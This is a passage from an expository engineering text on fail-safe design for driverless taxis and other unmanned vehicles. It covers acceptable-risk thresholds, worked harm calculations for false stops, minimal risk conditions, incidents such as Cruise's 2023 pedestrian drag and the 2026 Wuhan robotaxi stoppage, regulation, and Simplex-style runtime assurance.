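The process produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not specify exactly how much evidence is enough. Deciding what counts as acceptably safe also takes more than engineering.

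### How much risk is acceptable

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and also gives a version that replaces "freedom from" with "protection from". A fail-safe is a form of protection, but installing one does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The definition concerns the use of AI because the same program can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Habli considers general-purpose language models especially hard to assess, since their developers often avoid specifying a purpose and the companies that deploy them often cannot examine the model or its training data. The taxi's engineers at least knew it would drive on streets and could begin their hazard analysis there. Habli also counts psychological as well as physical harm, and wants engineers to consider discrimination,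 misinformation and loss of privacy whether or not these count as safety issues. This fits the harm software agents can do better than the car industry's definition does.

Habli regards acceptability as a social question and asks to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public tolerates far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aircraft. A regulator would therefore set a much stricter limit for driverless taxis if it held them to the standard of airlines rather than that of human drivers.

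Many people propose the second, which requires a driverless vehicle only to be as safe as one with a human driver. A workshop of 30 specialists in Dublin discussed it in 2022, and Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report three difficulties. The first is a lack of data. To show with 95% confidence that a taxi hurts somebody less than once in a million hours, a fleet would need to drive about three million hours without hurting anyone. A fleet that was only just safe enough would pass this test one time in twenty.

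The comparison can also hide new dangers, such as hacking. Everyday accidents might become rarer even as the worst possible accident became much worse, since one bad software update could reach every taxi at once. A limit based on human drivers may also be too lenient if the technology could do much better.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. They may stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, has suggested that an annual risk of death to a member of the public is normally intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between these limits, employers must keep looking for worthwhile improvements.

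A fixed limit would let the taxi company stop reducing risk once it met that limit. Under ALARP, the company should still make a modest software change that would let the taxi reach the shoulder, even if stopping in the traffic lane already meets the limit. Jenihhin and colleagues suggest that engineers can use ALARP where no standard settles the matter, provided they justify the risk by the benefit to society.

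In practice, several parties set the threshold. Legislators and regulators fix some limits in advance, the company makes the first judgement about what is practicable, and a court may reject that judgement after an accident. Habli argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part from the beginning. McDermid and colleagues assess social acceptability in a separate process, and the results influence what engineers treat as acceptably safe.

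### The harm done by false stops

To decide whether a fail-safe is worth having, engineers have to count the harm it causes as well as the harm it prevents. These figures for the taxi's front sensor are invented:

- The sensor fails once in 10,000 hours.
- If the taxi drives on after a failure, somebody gets hurt in 5% of cases.
- The taxi detects 99% of failures.
- It makes one false stop per 1,000 hours.
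- A stop in the traffic lane hurts somebody in 0.2% of cases, and a stop on the shoulder in 0.02%.

Without a fail-safe, the rate of harm is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With one, it is

H = λ(1 − c)p_d + λc·p_s + f·p_s

where λ is the failure rate, c the detection coverage, f the rate of false stops, p_d the probability of harm if the taxi drives on, and p_s the probability of harm in a stop. The three terms cover failures that the taxi misses, stops after real failures, and false stops. In millionths per hour, they come to:

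| Source of harm | No fail-safe | Stops in lane | Stops on shoulder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving on after a failure | 5.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Stops after real failures | 0 | 0.198 | 0.020 |
| False stops | 0 | 2.000 | 0.200 |
| Total | 5.000 | 2.248 | 0.270 |

At these rates, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 4,000 hours a year would have 20 cases of harm a year with no fail-safe, about nine if the taxis stop in the lane and about one if they stop on the shoulder. False stops cause eight of the nine cases with lane stops because the fleet makes about 4,000 false stops a year and only about 400 justified ones. Each false stop is no more dangerous than a justified one.

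The fail-safe would no longer be worth having if false stops rose to about one every 420 hours when the taxi stops in its lane, or about one every 41 hours when it stops on the shoulder.

Better detection coverage does not necessarily make the taxi safer. A more sensitive detector might catch 99.9% of failures but double the false stops. If the taxi stops in its lane, the rate of harm would then rise from about 2.2 to 4.2 per million hours. A cruder detector that catches only 90% of failures but causes one false stop per 10,000 hours would lower the rate to about 0.9. Because the cruder detector misses ten times as many failures as the original, it would do much worse against the level D integrity target, which covers violations of the safety goal but not needless stops.

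Weighting collisions by severity could reverse that preference. If hitting a pedestrian does ten times as much damage as a typical collision during a stop, the original detector scores about 2.7 and the crude one about 5.4, compared with 50 for a taxi with no fail-safe. An engineer must therefore decide how many minor injuries count as much as one serious injury before choosing between the detectors.

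The probabilities are uncertain too. If driving on hurts somebody in 2% of cases instead of 5%, the taxi with no fail-safe hurts somebody at a rate of 2.0 millionths per hour, slightly better than the taxi that stops in the lane. Stopping on the shoulder is still about eight times better than either. That conclusion is much less sensitive to the exact probabilities, but it assumes that a taxi with a failed front sensor can still find the shoulder and get there safely.

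Leveson distrusts such calculations altogether. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she writes that virtually every accident she has studied involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because studying accidents leaves out the systems whose assessments proved right. Her stronger argument is that most assessments include only random hardware failures, treat those failures as independent, and leave out software and human decisions. The taxi calculation can help an engineer choose between two ways of stopping, but it cannot show that the taxi is safe, because it covers only one sensor.

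Hansson draws a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. The probabilities are known under risk, as at a roulette table, but not under uncertainty, as when choosing between two dinner parties. Engineers face considerable uncertainty, including failures that nobody has foreseen. In the thesis *Safety and decision-making*, Möller argues that safety must therefore include reducing uncertainty as well as risk. On this view, the automatic railway brake's ability to handle faults that nobody listed also counts towards its safety.

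Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with convincing plans for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and an error would be disastrous. The same reasoning favours keeping the taxi's fail-safe even when the calculation shows no gain. But unused lifeboats do almost no harm, whereas taxis that stop in the lane injure about eight people a year in false stops alone, so the engineer needs a stronger reason to keep the fail-safe.

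### Who bears the risk

The fail-safe also changes who is at risk, which the totals in the table don't show. A taxi that drives on with a failed sensor mainly endangers pedestrians and others in front of it, while one that stops in the lane mainly endangers its own passenger and people behind it, such as a motorcyclist following too closely. The fail-safe cuts the first risk from 5.0 to 0.05 millionths per hour but creates a second risk of about 2.2 millionths per hour. The total drops by more than half, but most of the remaining risk is to people whom the failed sensor would not have endangered.

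A company that estimated its 0.2% from collision reports would leave out indirect harm, such as harm to a patient in a delayed ambulance. Thieme and colleagues point out that even a collision between two empty vehicles could endanger people by blocking an evacuation route or the way to a hospital. They also cite robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco as evidence that stopping is not always the safest way to fail.

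The passenger chose to take the taxi and gets a ride, and the company earns a fare, but the motorcyclist gets neither. Habli recommends identifying who benefits from a system, who bears its risks and whose freedom it restricts, and then asking whether the distribution is fair. He considers it counterproductive to settle safety first and leave fairness for later. In "Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety", Koopman and Widen make a similar case against relying on risk totals, and consider law, ethics and equity alongside the risk figures.

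One remedy is to report the risk separately for passengers, for people in front of the taxi and for people behind it, and to set a limit for each. Otherwise the company can trade one group's safety for another's without anyone noticing. False stops annoy passengers and lose the company fares, so it has a reason to make its detector less sensitive. That would make the ride smoother and the motorcyclist behind safer, but it would put the pedestrian in the lane at greater risk.

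## The safe state of a vehicle with no driver

In the previous section's risk figures, a stop on the shoulder is the taxi's safe state and a stop in the traffic lane is a more dangerous substitute. Engineers who design driverless vehicles generally avoid calling either stop safe. They call the end of an emergency stop a *minimal risk condition*. Passengers can still be in serious danger when a vehicle reaches it. In Wuhan in 2026, some driverless taxis stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with passengers inside.

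### The least risk available

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines a *minimal risk condition* in J3016, its standard on driving automation, as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) quotes this definition from the 2021 edition. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings the vehicle to this condition, which might be braking over 20 metres or driving slowly for a kilometre to the next exit.

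Many things besides broken parts can make the manoeuvre necessary. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons, including a power failure, a lost radio connection, sudden ice, fog banks and passengers who interfere with the controls. Some of these take the vehicle outside its *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for.

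J3016 calls for reducing risk but sets no limit on how much may remain. Stolte and colleagues found that other standards differed on whether the resulting condition counts as safe. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with the safe state of ISO 26262. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, distinguished between the two, so a vehicle could be in a minimal risk condition while its risk exceeded the accepted level.

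The final ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) have since replaced these two documents, but newer work still distinguishes the two terms. Kröger and Brettin, citing ISO 23793-1:2024, a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, describe the minimal risk condition as the one with the least risk in the current situation, which is not necessarily a safe state. Because the terms differ, a manufacturer that wants to show its taxi is fail-safe must show both that the taxi always stops and that the risk is acceptable in the places where it stops.

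Whether stopping makes a driverless vehicle safe depends partly on other people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the minimal risk condition assumes both that a vehicle is less likely to crash if it moves less and that everyone around it can adapt when it is slow or stationary.

### Planning the stop in advance

Safe Halt, the emergency-stop function described earlier, comes from a German research project called UNICARagil. It has to work even when the normal driving software can no longer plan a stop. Stolte and colleagues describe the design:

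1. While the normal software is working, it plans the path it intends to drive. It also plans an emergency path from the vehicle's current position to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along the way.
2. A separate set of sensors watches the corridor along the emergency path and produces a list of obstacles.
3. Safe Halt works out how fast the vehicle can travel along the emergency path without hitting any of them.
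4. A selector checks the health of the various subsystems and sends either the normal path or the emergency path to the steering and brakes.

The normal software therefore chooses the stopping place before it fails, and Safe Halt only has to follow a path and control the speed. Safe Halt needs separate sensors because, if it relied on the taxi's broken front sensor, it would receive the same stale picture of an empty lane and could follow its emergency path into a pedestrian. The selector must also keep working after the failure.

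The design has a weakness at the first step. If the normal software has already misinterpreted the street, its emergency path may end somewhere unsuitable, such as a tram track misclassified as a lay-by. The separate sensors would detect a tram standing on the track, but not necessarily that trams use it.

Ackermann tested Safe Halt in simulation, on hardware rigs and in prototype vehicles. The function met its requirements, and he recommended validating it next in public traffic. Those tests concern whether the vehicle reaches its stopping place without a collision, not whether it is safe once it gets there. Stolte and colleagues leave that question open. In a footnote, they presume a proof that the minimal risk condition is a safe state and say that providing one needs further research.

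Ackermann suggests choosing the stopping place by weighing the length of the manoeuvre against the risk that remains at the end. That comparison also requires an estimate of how long the vehicle will stand there. Suppose the earlier figures, a 0.2% chance of harm for a stop in the lane and 0.02% for one on the shoulder, are for a 20-minute wait. The risk is then 0.01% a minute in the lane and 0.001% on the shoulder. Suppose also that the shoulder begins 200 metres ahead, and that driving there with a failed sensor has a 0.04% chance of hurting somebody.

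Waiting on the shoulder instead of in the lane lowers the risk by 0.009 percentage points per minute, so driving there reduces the total risk if the taxi will be stopped for more than about four and a half minutes. For a two-hour wait, the total risk is 1.2% in the lane and 0.16% on the shoulder. The taxi has to choose where to wait before the arrival time of help is known.

Vehicles with a narrow job can avoid much of this difficulty. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) describes an unmanned protective vehicle that follows a leading vehicle along the hard shoulder, 80 to 100 metres behind it. Its safe state is also called Safe Halt, although the design is different. Having one clear safe state helped make the project feasible. The paper notes that it is difficult to define a safe state for every scenario when a vehicle has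 a wider range of functions.

### The wrong moment

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

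In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

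The car had already stopped and should have stayed there. It caused further harm by moving off to reach a better stopping place. A human driver who had just felt an impact would probably have got out to look before moving.

Clearing the road after a minor collision is still sensible, since a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described its policy in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, released with replies from other operators, including the driverless lorry company Aurora (2026). Waymo's cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a remote employee has confirmed it. This policy is safe only if the car can also detect a person underneath it.

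Stopping suddenly can also be a mistake. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the following year to correct their braking.

Suppose a motorcyclist is riding 10 metres behind the taxi at the same 15 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s². If the taxi brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by almost 7 metres before the rider reacts, and the motorcycle then hits the taxi at a relative speed of about 9 m/s. If the taxi brakes at 2 m/s², the rider stays more than 6 metres behind. Gentle braking is better when the lane ahead is empty and hard braking when a pedestrian is in it, but a taxi with a failed front sensor cannot detect the difference.

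### The wrong place

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop from 15 m/s, and 120 metres from 30 m/s, a typical motorway speed. Kröger and Brettin therefore consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe, and think remote staff should try to get the vehicle back into traffic or onto the shoulder. A stop in a town is less dangerous, because the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles.

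Moving a stranded vehicle has its own dangers. The connection to the remote operator may fail halfway, the faulty vehicle may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks.

To avoid this, they suggest keeping automated vehicles off roads where the manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place. That could exclude many tunnels, bridges and elevated roads. The alternative is to build vehicles that can leave such a road after a failure. On an elevated road with no shoulder for 2 kilometres, a taxi travelling at 15 m/s would need working brakes, steering and sensors for more than two minutes after the fault.

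A good stopping place can become a bad one when an ambulance or fire engine needs to get through. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the letter was clearly aimed at Waymo, which then had driverless services in 11 US cities.

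NHTSA did not report how many of these incidents were emergency stops, so the letter is weak evidence about fallback systems. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term that ISO 21448 uses for limitations in equipment that has not broken. It also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

### A whole fleet at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went out, and mobile phone networks failed in places. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city, and that many of them stopped and blocked traffic.

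Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that they were making the safest choice. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

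Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. When one car asks for help, it may wait only a few seconds, but the delay grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time. If all 70 had been available to San Francisco and each had taken 20 seconds per request, they could have answered 210 requests a minute. They would have kept up with 200 requests a minute, but at 300 the backlog would have grown by 90 a minute. After five minutes, 450 cars would have been waiting, and the next car to ask would have waited more than two minutes.

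The waiting cars can also obstruct one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since been giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for human checks, but it also removes some checks that the company had considered prudent.

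The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reported that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. Driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped on main roads and elevated highways. A traffic police officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 taxis had stopped. Local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

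The doors opened, but Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) described passengers who were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. A message on one passenger's screen said staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. In the example above, the decision whether to drive on to the shoulder depends on whether the wait will be five minutes or two hours.

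Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. A Chinese technology column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), said that the taxis had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped them where they were, and that several other vehicles hit them from behind. This explanation is unofficial but plausible, since a customer service agent had told one passenger that the network was at fault. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause. By then, the taxis had returned to some outlying districts.

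If the column is right, every taxi may have done exactly what its designers intended. A taxi that stops because it has lost its connection blocks one lane for a while. But the shared connection is a common cause of failure, so a hundred taxis can stop on the same evening and block the routes that traffic, rescuers and the company's own staff would use to get around the stopped taxis.

A safety case for a fleet therefore needs to cover how many vehicles could stop together. An operator can reduce that number by installing new software on a few cars at a time and by making each car able to leave the road without a connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving if they lose contact with remote staff, until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

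### What regulators require

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane while a driver remains at the wheel. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may stop in its lane, even on a motorway, and it must not move off again without manual input.

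That last rule does not suit a driverless taxi. Under a 2019 UN framework document, automated vehicles in general should detect their own failures, recognise when they have left their intended conditions and bring themselves to a minimal risk condition. UN regulators have since drawn up a wider regulation that also covers driverless vehicles and requires the manufacturer to present a safety case.

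According to Kröger and Brettin, European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1:2024 is stricter because it always requires a person to be involved. A human check helps with faults that the vehicle cannot diagnose itself, but it slows recovery when many vehicles stop at once. If each check took five minutes, 70 people would need about 71 minutes to release 1,000 cars.

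Kröger and Brettin find that rules and standards give little detail about what happens after the stop. EU rules leave the operating procedures to the manufacturer. The rules also do not cover how to remove a vehicle whose fault remains, or what to do with one that can still drive but has lost something such as its backup power supply. To explore such cases, the researchers held two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and worked through five causes of a stop. In most of the cases they examined, the vehicle could reach its minimal risk condition safely, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. These are judgements by a small group about private cars, so they give little indication of how often either outcome occurs.

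The United States relies mainly on manufacturers to assess their own vehicles, although some states set requirements. Arizona, for example, requires a vehicle without a human driver to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. NHTSA's press release about the July letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, announced work on national performance standards and the agency's first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. The release includes no requirement for how or where a vehicle must stop.

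China has gone further on the problem that Wuhan seems to have exposed. According to the column on the stoppage, a draft mandatory national standard completed in June 2026 requires the vehicle to handle the situation with its own equipment when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could no longer make a safe response depend on a remote employee.

### The case for stopping

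Stopping is a good default because the vehicle can do it without knowing what has gone wrong. If the vehicle keeps moving with an unknown fault, it may hit somebody at full speed, and it creates new hazards as it goes. Once it has stopped, other people have time to see it and respond, at least on a street where they have room to.

Operators also argue that a safe stop should not depend on remote staff. Aurora's remote specialists can send guidance to a lorry but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a request for help, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder from the lane next to it, at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

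Widely reported failures give a poor idea of how often stops go wrong. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so one bad stop per million miles would mean about four a week. Those stops might still do less harm than the cars would have done by driving on. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Waymo treats its detailed figures on remote assistance as confidential. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after finding that standards and staff qualifications varied widely between companies.

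The operators' argument is strongest for a vehicle that can choose where to stop, and much weaker for one that halts wherever it is, as the taxis in Wuhan did. But a vehicle that has lost all its sensors may have no better option than to brake in its lane. For a car on an ordinary street, stopping is still the best default, provided that its designers treat choosing a place as part of stopping and arrange for somebody to deal with the car afterwards.

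### Vehicles that cannot rest

A drone that loses its radio link may still work perfectly, but its operator can no longer direct it. Common autopilots let the operator choose in advance whether the drone will then hover, land on the spot, fly home or continue the mission. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery, and a drone that lands on the spot may come down on a road. Flying home is a common choice, and the drone usually climbs first to clear nearby obstacles.

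Wind can make it impossible for a drone to return home. Suppose a drone that flies at 10 m/s loses its link 3 kilometres from home. In still air it gets back in five minutes. Against a 6 m/s headwind, it moves over the ground at only 4 m/s and needs twelve and a half minutes. If it has ten minutes of battery left, it has to land along the way. While the link is still working, the drone's software should therefore keep comparing the remaining charge with the energy needed to get home.

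A fleet of drones, like a fleet of taxis, can fail together. If a hundred delivery drones lose the same radio network, they may all fly back to the same depot at once. Assigning them different heights and landing places reduces the risk of collisions.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, because its wings need air moving over them. The nearest it can come to waiting is to fly in circles, whose radius is

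r = v²/(g tan φ)

where v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle at which the aircraft banks. At 25 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 110 metres, so even a small aircraft needs a clear area more than 200 metres across. After a set time, it can fly to a prearranged landing site. If its engine stops, it has to come down within gliding distance. An aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends can travel 1.2 kilometres from a height of 120 metres.

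In shared airspace, the response must also be predictable, so that air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away. An unmanned aircraft in the United States can transmit transponder code 7400 to show that it has lost its link. In August 2010, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault prevented it from turning back as planned. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

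A ship that stops its engines can still drift with the wind and current, and an anchor works only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed can hold it. A ship drifting at 2 knots towards a shore 6 nautical miles away has three hours to restart its engines or get help. In a harbour it may have only minutes. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore. About four minutes later it struck a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and the collapse killed six people working on the road above. The ship had a crew and pilots on board who dropped an anchor, but the anchor could not stop the ship in time.

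An unmanned ship's fallback has to change along the route. In open water, the ship can drift or use its thrusters to hold its position. In a shallow anchorage, it can drop anchor. In a narrow channel or near a bridge, it needs enough working power and steering to get clear before it stops.

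## Failures the system does not notice

A fail-safe response needs a trigger, but some failures give no signal that they have happened. A drone can detect that it has lost its radio link, and a ship's crew knows when the engines have stopped. Software that has learned to recognise pedestrians, however, can receive a clear picture of one and still report an empty lane with high confidence. It carries on running with every part in working order, and the component that made the mistake cannot trigger the fail-safe response.

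Engineers have tried three remedies. They can let a simple, proven controller overrule the complex software, add a detector that raises an alarm when the input looks unfamiliar, or forbid any movement whose plan does not already end in a safe stop.

### Hazards without faults

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. McDermid and colleagues say it is concerned with showing that a vehicle's nominal behaviour, meaning what it does when nothing has broken, is safe.

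Failures are difficult to notice in learned components because nobody writes down exactly what these components should do. Engineers train them on a large number of examples, then use them in scenes that were not among those examples. No line of code defines a pedestrian, so engineers have no definition to correct when a self-driving taxi fails to detect somebody carrying a large sheet of plywood.

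Engineers can still require a certain result, for example that the taxi detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres. But that requirement allows one miss in a thousand, so a taxi that overlooks a pedestrian and hits them may have met its specification.

The measured error rate may also be wrong for the street where the taxi drives. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier research that training examples may leave out situations that matter for safety, and that a model's error rate may be unreliable. Two training runs on the same examples can also produce models that behave differently.

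*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls these mistakes "long-tail faults" because they come from many situations that are each rare. It cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel, too little for a person to notice, drastically altered a learned component's output.

### Fault tolerance and robustness

Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004), in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, set out to separate two words that roboticists and computer scientists were using for similar things. "Robustness" was especially vague, and the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre, had recorded seventeen definitions of it. Strictly speaking, Lussier and colleagues wrote, robustness covers every kind of adverse situation, including faults. They thought a narrower meaning would be more useful:

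- *fault tolerance* is delivering correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug;
- *robustness* is delivering correct service in adverse situations that come from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light.

Fault tolerance and robustness require different equipment. A second, identical camera lets the taxi tolerate a broken camera, but in thick fog both cameras fail to show the pedestrian. For robustness, designers combine sensors with different limitations, such as a camera, a laser sensor and a bumper. They also program the software to track how uncertain its estimates are and to make a new plan when the old one no longer fits.

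Lussier and colleagues admit that faults are not always easy to distinguish from environmental causes, especially for sensors. Suppose the low sun turns the taxi's camera image white. The cause is the environment if the lens is clean, but at least partly a fault if a scratch on the lens is spreading the glare. The software receives the same white image either way and should slow the taxi down. The distinction helps engineers decide what to build and test, but the taxi cannot rely on it while driving.

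### Whether "fail-safe" still applies

Suppose the taxi's learned software overlooks a pedestrian while performing within specification, and a separate system stops the taxi in time. Was that a fail-safe response?

On a strict reading, the taxi's stop was not fail-safe. Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy reserves the fail-safe class for systems with a fault present, and this taxi has none. Atakishiyev and colleagues similarly define a fail-safe as an automated car's ability to bring itself to a safe stop when its primary functions fail or meet an error and no backup driver is present. On this reading, the stop would count as robustness, and engineers would test it as part of ordinary driving. The strict reading keeps fail-safe claims easy to check, because a tester can cut each cable on a list but cannot produce every pedestrian that the software would overlook.

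Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure by what the system is for, so a taxi that would have run somebody over has failed, whatever its specification allows. Bansal and colleagues apply the same group's definition of a fault to misclassified and undetected objects. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff (2016) go further and use "fail-safe" for a manoeuvre that protects a car when another driver does something unexpected, even though nothing in the car has broken.

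The wider reading is more useful to pedestrians, and it can still satisfy the first of the five conditions for a fail-safe claim if the manufacturer describes the failure by its effect, as "a pedestrian is in the lane and missing from the software's picture of it". Detection coverage is harder to state for overlooked pedestrians than for a cracked connector, where engineers can test the check directly. Coverage for pedestrians depends on the light, the weather, the street and what people are wearing, so the figure means little unless the manufacturer also reports the conditions in which it was measured.

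### A simple controller that can take over

*Simplex* is a design in which complex software controls a machine only while a simpler controller could still rescue it. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits the design to a 2001 publication by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In the taxi it would work like this:

1. The complex controller, which may be a learned one, proposes an action.
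2. A decision module calculates whether the taxi would still be in a state from which the simple controller could keep it safe.
3. If so, the taxi carries out the proposal. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The simple controller does not need to be capable of the complex one's job, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. Driving across a city may need learned software that nobody can fully verify, but a simple controller can brake in a straight line without it, and engineers can verify that controller much more thoroughly.

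The general name for this arrangement is *runtime assurance*, and aerospace engineers have applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. Lussier and colleagues described a similar mechanism, the *safety bag*, which intercepts commands and rejects any that break a fixed set of rules. Rackham, a robot tour guide at a space museum in Toulouse, had one in its software architecture.

A second copy of the learned software would be a poor substitute for the simple controller because it would probably miss the same pedestrian. According to *GURU*, such shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital control systems.

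The decision module also needs a true picture of the street. If it takes its list of obstacles from the software that overlooked the pedestrian, it will approve a steady speed. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, therefore gives the safety equipment its own obstacle detector. The detector works on measurements from a lidar, a sensor that finds distances with laser pulses, and uses conventional geometry in place of machine learning. It only determines whether something is there, not what it is. Its designers could prove that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

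y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. Suppose, with invented values, that k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector then guarantees to find anything at least 0.9 metres tall at 40 metres, and anything at least 0.5 metres tall at 20 metres. If the taxi must be certain of stopping for an obstacle half a metre tall, it can count on only 20 metres of warning, and that limits its speed.

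Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, and it can slow the vehicle considerably even when the learned software is right. The safety layer designed by Bansal and colleagues intervenes more gradually. When the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the layer sends back the limit the action would break and requests another proposal. It takes over only if the new proposal is also unsafe.

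The proof that the action finally chosen is always safe rests on three assumptions. The first is that the checker never approves an unsafe action. The second is that the vehicle starts in a state where a safe action is available, and that each safe action leads to another such state. The third is that the safety software is running under the conditions its designers validated it for.

They also let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane's position, which safety certification standards normally prohibit. They justify this partly by arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output, so a mistake in one cannot spread to the other. But both can use the same sensor data, so a common cause such as dirt on one sensor could spoil both at once.

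The proof does not cover situations that break its assumptions. A person lying in the road might be only 0.3 metres high. With the values above, the detector is guaranteed to find them only within 10 metres, but the taxi needs about 19 metres to brake from 15 m/s. If the lidar keeps sending an old picture of an empty lane, the safety layer has no obstacle to react to. A cyclist who swerves across the taxi's path can also leave the taxi with no safe action.

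### Detecting unfamiliar input

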